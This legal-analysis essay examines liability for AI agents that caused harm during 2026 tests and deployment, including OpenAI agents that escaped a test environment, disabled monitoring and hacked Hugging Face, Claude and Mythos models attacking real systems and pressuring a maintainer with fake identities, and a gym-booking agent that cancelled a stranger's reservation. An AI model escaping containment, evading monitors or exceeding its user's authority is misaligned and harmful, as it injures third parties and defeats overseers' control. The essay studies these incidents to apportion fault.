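A public nuisance was traditionally something like a blocked road or a polluted river. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance as, among other things, anything that harms health or interferes with people's use of their property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. Courts also require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable, and the defendant must have created or helped create the nuisance. A public officer can then ask a judge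 to order the defendant to abate it, or remove the danger.

Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers everyone who depends on computers connected to the internet. He alleges that its agents also attacked databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office objects to making the public pay to protect itself from "OpenAI's unsafe experiments".

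A nuisance claim of this kind requires a continuing danger, and the state relies on events after July to show one. OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The state also notes that OpenAI announced on 25 September that it was pausing training of its most capable models, and ended the pause on 1 October.

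The most helpful precedent for California is *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which an appeal court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes. The companies had to pay into a fund to remove the paint, though they had stopped selling it decades earlier. But the court required proof that they had known of the hazard when they promoted the paint. If the same rule applies to OpenAI, the state will have to prove what the company knew. The state does not need to prove this to show that OpenAI's statements were deceptive.

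Other courts have resisted extending nuisance law. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because the company did not control the drugs after selling them. That objection is weaker here because OpenAI was not selling the research model and controlled the tests from beginning to end. Its conduct is closer to storing explosives in a town, which the law has long treated as a public nuisance because the danger exists before anything explodes.

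### Why the state did not plead negligence or a computer crime

A claimant in negligence must have suffered a loss, and most of the loss here fell on Hugging Face. A successful claim would also have brought compensation for past harm, whereas Bonta wants a judge to change how OpenAI runs its tests. Under both laws he chose, a public official can sue without having lost anything and ask for orders governing future conduct.

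A criminal case would have been much harder. Federal computer-crime law requires intentional access, California's statute requires knowing access, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the break-in or known about it while it was happening. Prosecutors would also have had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, whereas in a civil case the state only has to show that its account is more likely than not.

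Bonta accuses OpenAI of acting "knowingly", although the unfair competition claim does not require knowledge. The allegation helps with the nuisance claim, and judges consider wilfulness, among other factors, when setting penalties.

The state may also obtain documents through the lawsuit that it did not get through the subpoena. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports Bonta's complaint that OpenAI answered the subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. In a lawsuit, the state can question OpenAI's staff under oath and ask the judge to order disclosure.

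### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

Pointing out that other laboratories have the same problem is a poor legal defence, even if it is a fair political complaint. Learned Hand, the judge in the sunken barge case, dealt with a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about, and their owner pointed out that few tugs carried one. Hand answered that a whole industry may be too slow to take precautions. If every laboratory knew that agents tend to break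 out, it is also harder to call the breakout unforeseeable. OpenAI cannot simply blame the agents either, because California no longer lets a defendant escape liability by arguing that its AI acted autonomously.

OpenAI has better arguments against the nuisance claim. The intrusion lasted days, directly affected a small number of organisations and ended months before the suit. OpenAI has since isolated its test environments further, restricted their internet access and required reasoning monitors on all training and tests in which models of this capability use tools. A judge may hesitate to order OpenAI to abate a problem it says it has already fixed, or to supervise a laboratory's research. The state would answer that OpenAI also believed it had fixed the problem on 7 July.

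On deception, OpenAI can argue that phrases such as "robust monitoring" are too general to mislead anyone, and that it had publicly warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It can also point out that it disclosed its role a day after finding the evidence. But the warnings also support the deception claim, because a customer who reads that a company takes a danger seriously may reasonably conclude that the company has it under control.

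These are all untested allegations and arguments. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond.

### Whether OpenAI was negligent

Hugging Face is the natural claimant in negligence, but it is not a party to California's suit. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded to OpenAI's disclosure by saying he was grateful for the two companies' collaboration. Hugging Face has until at least July 2028 to sue.

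It would first have to overcome California's rule against recovering purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's supreme court held that local businesses could not recover income lost to a gas leak, because it had not injured them or damaged their property. Hugging Face would argue that the agents did interfere with its property, by taking over servers that it then had to clean up. Courts have not settled how widely that argument applies.

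The case for breach of duty is much stronger. Under Hand's formula, extending existing monitoring software to one more set of tests was a small burden, while a break-in by hundreds of skilled agents could do enormous damage. OpenAI would have lost some research time by postponing the restart until the monitors were running. After 5 July, it could no longer treat the probability of an escape as remote, because agents in the same test had just defeated its controls.

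OpenAI would reply that it had tested the environment and repaired the weaknesses it found, and that the agents then escaped through one nobody knew about. But only the type of harm has to be foreseeable, and on 8 May, two months before the break-in, an agent had already tried to get onto the internet to fetch files that it needed for its task but could not reach.

Outsiders had seen similar behaviour. Epoch AI reviewed earlier tests in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and concluded that nobody should have been surprised that the models could carry out such an attack, though the details would have been hard to predict. In one test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, accidentally gave a model an impossible task, and the model tried to get into the testing system. Epoch was writing with hindsight, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, but the tests it relied on were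 older.

OpenAI's own findings damage its case most on causation. It has said that its monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Its lawyers could object that an alert only helps if somebody acts on it, and that staff received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue, but that would be an awkward argument for OpenAI to make. It might do better to argue that Hugging Face's security weaknesses should reduce the damages, although a company that switched off safeguards on agents built to find such weaknesses would get limited sympathy.

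A claimant could not use OpenAI's later improvements to prove negligence, because California's evidence rules exclude later repairs for that purpose so that companies are not afraid to make them. The exclusion does not generally cover a company's own statements, such as OpenAI's admission that early signals should have triggered an earlier response. On the facts known so far, a jury could readily find that OpenAI was negligent.

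### Whether OpenAI was reckless

California has so far avoided saying whether OpenAI took the risk consciously. In the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs, and only ignoring them would be reckless. In a newsletter on 22 November, he wrote more bluntly that the company "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

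Recklessness is hard to prove here because different people at OpenAI knew different things. One team saw forbidden internet access in May, on-call staff handled the alert in June, and other staff dealt with the compromise in July. Their combined knowledge would make the restart look reckless. Courts disagree about whether they may combine employees' knowledge this way, and many require that at least one person had the guilty state of mind. California's rule on punitive damages is stricter still. The claimant must show by clear and convincing evidence that an officer, director or managing agent of the company consciously disregarded others' safety, or approved of someone else doing so.

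A few facts that only OpenAI's internal records and staff can supply would probably decide the matter.

| Unsettled fact | Would suggest negligence | Would suggest recklessness |
|---|---|---|
| Why staff let the run continue on 27 June | They thought the activity could not leave the laboratory | They knew that agents had already reached the internet |
| Who approved the restart on 7 July | Engineers who believed the repairs were sufficient | A manager who had heard about the earlier escapes |
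| Why the monitors did not cover these tests | Nobody thought of extending them | Somebody considered it and accepted the risk to save time or money |
| When staff learned of the 80 or more losses of control | Mostly during the review after July | Largely before the restart |

The published account suggests that nobody put the scattered warnings together, which is closer to negligence, but OpenAI wrote that account itself. The fourth question may matter most, because a manager who had seen dozens of escapes could hardly claim to have overlooked the risk of another. OpenAI's leaders have known everything in their own report since August, so another escape under similar conditions would look much more like recklessness.

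### Other states, and a suit against five companies

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint letter in which a coalition of state attorneys general demands information from OpenAI and asserts that it may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Like Bonta, the coalition relies on statutes that its members already enforce. European regulators may have fewer legal options. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the EU's incident-reporting rules may not cover the research model that did most of the hacking.

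States have brought the same two claims against AI companies over different harms. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users, especially children, alleging unfair trade practices and public nuisance. It also seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, which Bonta does not. A ruling on nuisance in one of these cases could influence the others, although a chatbot sold to the public raises different questions from an agent that escapes from a laboratory.

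Four days before California sued, four campaign groups brought a much broader case in the same court. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* seeks a court order but no damages, and relies only on that law.

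They argue that the companies know their systems do not reliably follow instructions, have no dependable way to control them, and keep making them more capable anyway. On this view, developing the most advanced models is itself the unfair practice, so the theory does not depend on a mistake in running any particular test, and more careful testing would not fix the problem. Their first example is the break-in at Hugging Face, followed by incidents involving other OpenAI and Anthropic agents.

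Much of their evidence consists of the companies' own warnings. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent, and a stock-market filing in which Anthropic doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic incident. These warnings are good evidence that the companies foresaw serious harm in general, but much weaker evidence of whether a company took proper care on a particular day. OpenAI's incident reports are far more useful for that. If courts relied heavily on general warnings, companies would have a reason to stop publishing them.

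Unlike Bonta, the groups must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, as the Unfair Competition Law has required of private claimants since 2004. The California Supreme Court eased this requirement for organisations in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), holding that staff time diverted to countering a practice can count as a loss. A group that spent its resources responding to escaped agents might meet this requirement, but it would still have to connect that spending to each of the five companies.

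Even then, a judge would have to decide what to order. An order requiring OpenAI to monitor its security tests would be manageable. But California judges can decline to issue injunctions under this law that would require them to settle complex economic policy, which gives them an obvious reason to refuse to stop five companies from building more capable AI.

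## Tests by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that reached real systems

OpenAI's agents had to break out of a closed test environment before they could attack Hugging Face. In two other groups of tests that came to light that summer, the models already had internet access. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had told its models that they had no internet access when they did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests companies' models for the British government, had deliberately turned on the connection. OpenAI had also filled every role in its own test, whereas each of the other two groups of tests involved at least two organisations that could blame one another.

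### An open connection that nobody noticed

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 runs of its own security tests. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, and in August it found a fourth, from January. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

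According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), an outside testing firm, Irregular, supplied the environment and chose the name of at least one fictional target. Anthropic wrote the instructions, telling Claude that it had no internet access but not which systems belonged to the exercise. Like OpenAI, Anthropic ran its models without their usual filters. The environment was connected to the internet because of what Anthropic calls a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, and neither company knew the connection was open.

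| Model | What led it outside the exercise | Who suffered harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | That company and its users: the model copied login details and several hundred database records, and deleted a user's account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It tried to reach its target through a public software library | Fifteen outside systems ran its malicious software; Anthropic believes all belonged to security firms, and the model entered one firm's database |
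| An internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | An unrelated company, whose systems the model entered before it stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target and could not end the task | An unrelated third party, and one person whose personal information the model read |

The two organisations Anthropic contacted first had not noticed the intrusions. Their claims would mostly be for exposed data and the cost of investigating. The security firm might not recover its full loss, because its scanner leaked its login details to a package it was checking for malware.

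A company that hires an independent contractor is not normally liable for the contractor's carelessness. US courts make an exception for inherently dangerous work, and a victim could argue that running an unrestrained hacking agent qualifies. But a victim may not need the exception, because Anthropic made mistakes of its own. It concedes that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the tests as they ran would have helped expose the problem sooner. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so there was time to intervene.

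In the January incident, the model tried eight times to quit an exercise it could no longer complete, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the exit command from working. A working command might have prevented the harm. When Anthropic later gave the research model a working command, it quit every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

### Whether the false instruction adds to the fault

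Telling Claude that it had no internet access was careless, because the safety of outsiders came to depend on a statement that nobody had properly checked. A site manager who tells a demolition crew that a building is empty, without having looked, is at fault in the same way. Anthropic did not deceive anyone in the legal sense, because a model is not a person. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular appears to have known of the internet connection, so this looks like negligence rather than recklessness.

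The false statement explains less of the harm than Anthropic first thought. In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the set-up and said it was arguably reasonable for the models to mistake real systems for simulated ones. It revised that view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which concludes that the models also acted recklessly and interpreted the evidence with a bias towards continuing. Much of the support for this conclusion comes from replays, in which researchers restart a model partway through a recorded run, change the information it sees and check whether it acts differently.

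The research model always stopped when researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that its surroundings were real, and never stopped when the statement said they were simulated. For that model, the false instruction plausibly contributed to the harm. Opus 4.7 had written that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which the model touched the system from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero.

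Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Strong hints that it was on the real internet made it more likely to mention possible harm but did not change its actions. It dropped its original plan only after a plain statement that the host it was dealing with was live on the public internet, and in 22 per cent of replays it still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

A victim's lawyer would therefore do better to attack what the instructions left out. Anthropic itself thinks Claude probably would not have gone online at all if the prompt had explained which systems were part of the exercise. Adding that explanation would have taken almost no effort, so leaving it out easily fails Learned Hand's test.

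It is harder to prove that the explanation would have prevented the harm. In replays, a reminder of the limits stopped Mythos 5 90 per cent of the time when it came immediately before the next step, but only 40 per cent of the time when it came three turns earlier. The original run was much longer than that, with nearly 1,900 actions. It is much easier to prove that isolating the test machines would have prevented the harm, because Anthropic accepts that the incidents would not have happened if the machines had been isolated.

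### A test with the internet switched on

AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

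In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, the person who approves changes. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic called the model's conduct severe and did not defend it.

AISI has acknowledged that it never told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and that errors in some prompts made it appear that no permitted solution existed. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. It discovered the problem when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and it shut the tests down within about an hour.

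### What happened when the model learned that its target was real

In October, AISI (2026) published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on how the model's own behaviour had contributed to the incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The researchers restarted the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and simulated the outside world's responses so that nobody could be harmed. Agents on long tasks work from a written summary of their work so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.

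Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even after the researchers had added all 16 pieces of information about the target. With only about four of them, it already answered more often than not, when asked separately, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. When the researchers then added an explicit order not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. These results support the case against a tester who sets no limits, but they also make it harder for the developer to blame the tester for misleading the model.

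The tendency was unusually strong in Mythos 5. Across 100 simulated scenarios, it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 32 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 1 per cent for Claude Opus 5. Newer Claude models may have done better partly because they recognised that they were being tested.

Meta confirmed a similar incident, covered in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed another, in which its model entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

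### Dividing fault between tester and developer

AISI would struggle to show that it took reasonable care. It already used fine-grained controls on internet access in all its other evaluations, so the precaution was familiar and practical. The earlier test in which it accidentally set an impossible task had also given it some warning. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face four days before the first of the 19 actions. AISI also admits that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

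Its best answer is that realistic testing serves the public. The Compensation Act 2006 allows English courts to consider whether requiring a precaution would prevent a desirable activity. Realism has value because behaviour in simulated tests can be hard to interpret. In AISI's later, wholly simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its results as fabricated in 89 per cent of runs. But this only supports giving agents some internet access, and does not explain why nobody filtered that access or watched how they used it.

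How well monitoring works can also depend on what the monitor is shown. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of its Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of actions, because the model's written reasoning described everything as simulated. When that reasoning was left out, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

AISI paused its highest-risk tests and had resumed most evaluations by October, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Unlike a Californian court, an English court may hear evidence of such improvements, but it would not treat them as an admission of fault.

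The developer's position is different, because a model's disregard of warning signs is not in itself anyone's legal fault. A claimant would have to trace it to carelessness by Anthropic in training the model, testing it or warning others about it. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained only one on exercises meant to teach it appropriate limits, such as stopping when a task is impossible. It released the other, which its staff found much more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving out those exercises a mistake that likely contributed to the model's unusual misbehaviour.

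Few claimants can point to a safer version of a product that the defendant had already built. But Anthropic's tests at the time showed only a small difference between the versions, within the normal variation between training runs, and Anthropic had weak evidence that the exercises made the model put less effort into tasks.

The question of warnings could be more serious. Anthropic had described milder forms of the problem in the reports it publishes with its models, so AISI had some notice. But on 24 July Anthropic discovered that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a test, and AISI's trouble with the same model lasted from 25 to 28 July. Anthropic says it notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. A court would want to know whether it also warned AISI, and when.

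Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, an English defendant who has paid for a loss can recover a share from anyone else liable for the same damage. Judges set the shares by asking how blameworthy each party was and how much it contributed to the harm. In AISI's test, AISI should bear most of the blame because it chose a goal that required hacking, removed the filters, opened the connection and ran the test to find out what the model could do. A developer that gives an unrestrained model to a professional tester can expect the tester to contain it. The developer's share should rise with how much it knew about the model but did not disclose.

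Anthropic cannot use this argument for its own tests, because it wrote the instructions and removed the filters as well as developing the model. Irregular's share of the liability would depend mostly on whether it had agreed to keep the machines offline.

### What a contract can settle

If Irregular had promised an isolated environment, Anthropic could recover from Irregular what it had to pay the victims, perhaps up to an agreed limit. If their contract was unclear about this, a court would have to divide the loss according to fault. A careful contract for testing would specify who must isolate and check the machines, who can stop a run, and which of a model's known tendencies the developer must disclose. It could also include an indemnity, which is a promise by one side to cover the other's liability. The 1978 Act leaves indemnities in force. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside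 partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards.

Victims can still sue whichever party was at fault, whatever the contract says. If the developer must indemnify the tester for every escape, the developer has a reason to press for milder tests and the tester has less reason to be careful. UK government departments also generally need Treasury approval before taking on unusual open-ended liabilities.

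### Suing a public tester

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so a claim over its tests is a claim against the Crown, the term English law uses for central government. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 makes the Crown liable for wrongs committed by its "servants or agents", but only if that person would also have been liable. Software cannot commit a legal wrong, so an AI agent is not an "agent" under the Act. A claimant would have to show that a person was careless, such as the official who approved open internet access.

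Being a public body gives AISI little further protection. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), police officers arresting a suspected drug dealer in the street knocked over an elderly passer-by. The UK Supreme Court held that public bodies owe the same duty as anyone else not to injure people through their own actions, although they are usually not liable for failing to protect people from harm by others. AISI started the agents itself, so it could not easily argue that somebody else caused the harm.

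The main obstacle to a claim is that nobody seems to have suffered a loss that a court would compensate. English negligence law rarely covers purely financial harm between strangers, and it is even less likely to cover the time a maintainer spends rejecting bad code. If the code had been accepted and had damaged users' computers, those users would have had a much better claim. Anyone whose personal data an agent took could also claim under UK data-protection law, which binds government departments and covers distress.

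English courts cannot issue injunctions against the Crown in ordinary civil claims, so a claimant could not get the kind of order that California wants against OpenAI. Someone who wanted to stop the tests would have to seek judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully.

A victim in the United States would probably have to sue in England, since US law gives foreign states immunity from most lawsuits. The exception for injury and property damage in the United States is narrow. In *Doe v. Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* (2017), a federal appeals court dismissed a Maryland man's claim that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware, because part of the alleged wrong had happened abroad.

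A US federal agency that ran such a test would have a different defence, because the Federal Tort Claims Act bars claims over officials' policy judgments, even bad ones. The agency would say that opening the internet connection was a policy judgment, made so that the test would be realistic. It would have more trouble saying that about an error in a prompt.

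## An AI assistant that cancelled a stranger's gym booking

In April 2026 a man in Melbourne asked an AI agent to book him a pilates class, and it removed another gym member from a waiting list. He had not asked it to hack anything, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all asked their models to do so. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) first reported the incident on 10 August and described it as the first known autonomous cyber attack in Australia.

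The man, Andrew Bird, is head of AI at the software company Affinda, according to Men's Fitness. He ran his assistant on OpenClaw, a free open-source program that lets a language model act through a user's accounts. The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to a BBC report reprinted as SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*. Bird had already used the assistant to manage his email and calendar and to book restaurants. He had set the assistant up himself, so he was both its deployer and its user.

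Bird first asked the assistant to get him into a popular morning class. It did, and within minutes reported that it had found a way to book classes weeks beyond the gym's normal limit. He was fourth on the waiting list for another class that week, so he asked whether it could move him to the top. The assistant replied that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It said it had tested this by cancelling the place of the first person on the list, and that Bird was now third.

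Bird told the assistant to put the person back, but it couldn't, because the booking system did check who was joining a waiting list and refused requests made on another member's behalf. The displaced member would have to rejoin at the back. The assistant apologised and promised to use a dry run next time, according to Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (2026). Bird then had it email the maker of the booking software about the flaw, and approved the message before it went out. Nobody appears to have told the member, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*.

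Nearly all of this comes from Bird and the messages he shared. Information Age reports that many readers were sceptical because his employer sells AI products. He has since deleted his blog post about the incident, and the booking company declined to discuss specific security matters.

### Whether he asked before the cancellation

The Next Web reads the ABC's report as saying that the agent cancelled the booking before Bird asked about the waiting list. The BBC, Information Age and Fox News say he asked first. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the ABC's wording, in which Bird asked and the agent then "came back and told Andrew that it had kicked another gym-goer off". So Bird asked before he knew about the cancellation, but the wording doesn't establish whether the agent had already cancelled the booking when he asked.

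The cancellation more likely happened after Bird asked. Cancelling the booking of the person at the front of a queue is an odd thing to test unless the aim is to move someone up. But the agent told Bird that he had "already" moved up, which fits either order. The booking system's records would probably show which came first, and a court could order the company to produce them.

The order affects how much blame Bird deserves. If he asked before the cancellation, he prompted the assistant to look for a way up the queue, although the gym offered no legitimate one, as the security researcher Florian Roth objected. If the cancellation came first, Bird had only given the assistant live access to the booking system and a class to book. Either way, he had not asked it to remove anyone.

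### Australia's computer offences

Australia's federal Criminal Code has several computer offences, including unauthorised modification of data, which AustLII's *Computer-Based Crime* lists alongside intrusion and malicious software. Two of the Code's offences nearly cover this case.

| Offence | State of mind required | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or modification of, data protected by an access control system | Intends the access or modification, and knows that it is unauthorised | 2 years |
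| Unauthorised modification of any data in a computer | Knows that the modification is unauthorised, and is reckless about whether it impairs access to data or the data's reliability | 10 years |

The state of Victoria, which includes Melbourne, has very similar offences. The federal offences can apply to a person who acts through software, because under the Code a person "causes" a modification if their conduct substantially contributes to it, as Bird's arguably did.

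The first offence is not made out because it requires intent, and Bird did not intend anyone's booking to be cancelled. There is also some doubt whether an access control system protected the waiting list, since the booking system let anyone cancel anyone else's booking.

The second offence is less clear. It specifies no state of mind for causing the modification, so the Code's default for results, recklessness, applies. The Code defines recklessness much as the American *Model Penal Code* does. A prosecutor could argue that Bird knew any interference with another member's booking would be unauthorised, and consciously risked the assistant interfering with one. The defence would reply that nobody can know a change is unauthorised without knowing that it is happening or about to happen. The defence's reading is more natural, and it would leave a gap like the one in US law.

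Even on the prosecutor's reading, the evidence against Bird is weak. He had just learned that the assistant would get round a booking limit, but deleting a stranger's place goes considerably further. The case against him would have been much stronger if he had answered its message by telling it to remove the two people still ahead of him, because he would then have intended the cancellations and known that they were unauthorised.

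### What a reasonable user would have foreseen

A civil claim does not require intent. AInauten's *AI agents aren't legally responsible for any harm that they cause* summarizes law professor Jeannie Paterson's argument that a deployer can be liable for unintended harm if it was foreseeable. Under Victoria's Wrongs Act 1958, a person is negligent only if they knew or should have known of a risk, the risk was "not insignificant", and a reasonable person in their position would have taken precautions. Courts weigh the burden of precautions against the likelihood and severity of harm, much as Learned Hand did, and also consider the social value of the activity.

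The displaced member would first have to show that Bird owed them a duty of care, which is difficult when the loss is purely financial. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), the High Court of Australia let potato growers recover lost sales from a company that had supplied diseased seed to a neighbouring farm, partly because the company knew of the risk to the growers, who could do nothing to protect themselves. The gym member could not protect themselves either, but Bird knew much less about the risk.

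Courts judge carelessness by what people could have known at the time. In the English case *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were paralysed in 1947 after disinfectant seeped into their anaesthetic through invisible cracks in glass ampoules. Doctors did not generally learn of this danger until 1951. The Court of Appeal found no negligence, and Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at the accident "with 1954 spectacles". Using the same ampoules after 1951 would have been careless. In Bird's case, the relevant date is April 2026, four months before the public heard about it.

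By then there had been some warnings about OpenClaw. In February an engineer reported that it had sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). Later that month Willison (2026) quoted a user whose OpenClaw agent had started deleting her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting. Both incidents showed that the software could act against its user's wishes, but neither involved breaking into anything.

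Early in the year, *Agentic AI*, by the Australian law firm Mallesons, gave companies a closer warning that agents facing an obstacle will try workarounds, "sometimes even hacking their way around security measures". Few people booking a gym class would have read it, but Bird works in AI, and a court could take that into account when considering a reasonable person "in his position". His assistant had also just told him that it had evaded the gym's booking limit. If he then asked it to move him up the list, there is a respectable case that he was negligent even in April, but the case is weak if the cancellation came first.

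By early August an ordinary user had more reason for caution, because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their break-ins. Those involved security tests with the usual filters off, so a private user could still reasonably have thought a household assistant was different. That belief became much less reasonable after the ABC's story.

A day later the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security and electronic intelligence agency, published advice about the case. ASD (2026) gave it as an example of "specification gaming", in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves a goal but conflicts with what the user meant. The agency told individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and have a person review and approve their actions, particularly actions that might affect other people.

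A court can use such advice as evidence of what a careful person would do, although it is not law. The advice about approving actions that affect other users applies directly to this case. The advice about low-risk tasks would not have helped much, since most people would call a gym booking low-risk.

By December the BBC, Fox News and PBS had covered the incident. Someone who now gives an agent unsupervised access to a booking system and asks it to move them up a full waiting list would therefore struggle to argue that they could not have foreseen it removing another person. Precautions are also easy to take. The TechRadar writer Graham Barlow tells his agents to use only the options an ordinary user has and to do nothing irreversible without asking. An approval step enforced by the software is safer, as the user whose inbox was deleted found.

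However, publicity does not make the harm more likely. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from leading laboratories will usually refuse to behave this way. If so, a user in December could argue that the risk had become insignificant even as it became widely known. That argument would succeed only if the models refused very reliably, because confirming a cancellation takes a few seconds.

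### Ratification

Bird's behaviour after he learned of the cancellation also matters, because under the doctrine of ratification, a person who knowingly adopts an unauthorised act is liable as if they had authorised it from the start. A person can ratify an act in words or by keeping a benefit they were free to refuse. If a friend had deleted the member's booking at the gym's front desk as a favour to Bird, and Bird found out and was happy to keep the higher place, a court could hold both of them liable.

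Here the actor is software rather than a friend. Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland argues that "AI agent" is a technological label and that such systems cannot be legal agents because they cannot give legal assent, according to Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026). Mallesons likewise treats them as IT systems. On that view, ratification in the strict sense cannot apply. A court could still reach a similar result by treating the user's decision to keep an improper advantage as his own conduct, and as evidence of what he had been willing to accept from the start.

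Bird told the assistant to reverse the cancellation and then reported the flaw, rather than adopting what it had done. He remained one place higher on the list, but Fox News notes that this did not get him into the class. He could also have asked the gym to restore the member's place. If he had been offered a spot because of the cancellation, accepting it would have been hard to defend.

The early bookings are different because he could have cancelled them. If he knew how the assistant had obtained them and kept them anyway, he accepted that it had broken the gym's rules. That would not make him liable for the later cancellation, but it would make his surprise at the cancellation less convincing.

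### Dividing a loss of A$1,000

The real member lost very little. Two days after the story broke, Gupta (2026) noted in *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security* that no formal complaint had been reported. Suppose instead that the class was the last session of a paid course, that a place opened up and the member would have taken it, and that missing the class forfeited a fee of A$1,000.

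The technology lawyer Hayden Delaney told the ABC that the possible defendants included the user, the designer of the agent software, the model's developer and the operator of the vulnerable system. Here the operator is the company that sold the gym its booking software. The figures below are only an illustration, since no court has decided such a case. They are based on the assumptions that a court found all four careless and that Bird asked about the waiting list before the cancellation.

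| Party | Illustrative share | Fact that would raise it | Fact that would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller of the booking system | A$400 | Somebody had reported the missing check before April | The gym had ignored an update that fixed it |
| User | A$300 | He had switched off an approval step | The records show that the cancellation came before his request |
| Developer of the model | A$200 | Its tests had shown the model trying out security flaws on real people's accounts | It had told makers of agent software to require approval for such actions |
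| Makers of the agent software | A$100 | The software offered no reliable way to require approval | The user had ignored its recommended settings |

The seller gets the largest share because its mistake was basic. It had written a check for making reservations and joining waiting lists but not for cancellations, where the same check would have stopped both this agent and any malicious gym member. The seller can fairly object that it did not cancel anyone's booking, and a judge who gave that objection more weight might assign the user the larger share.

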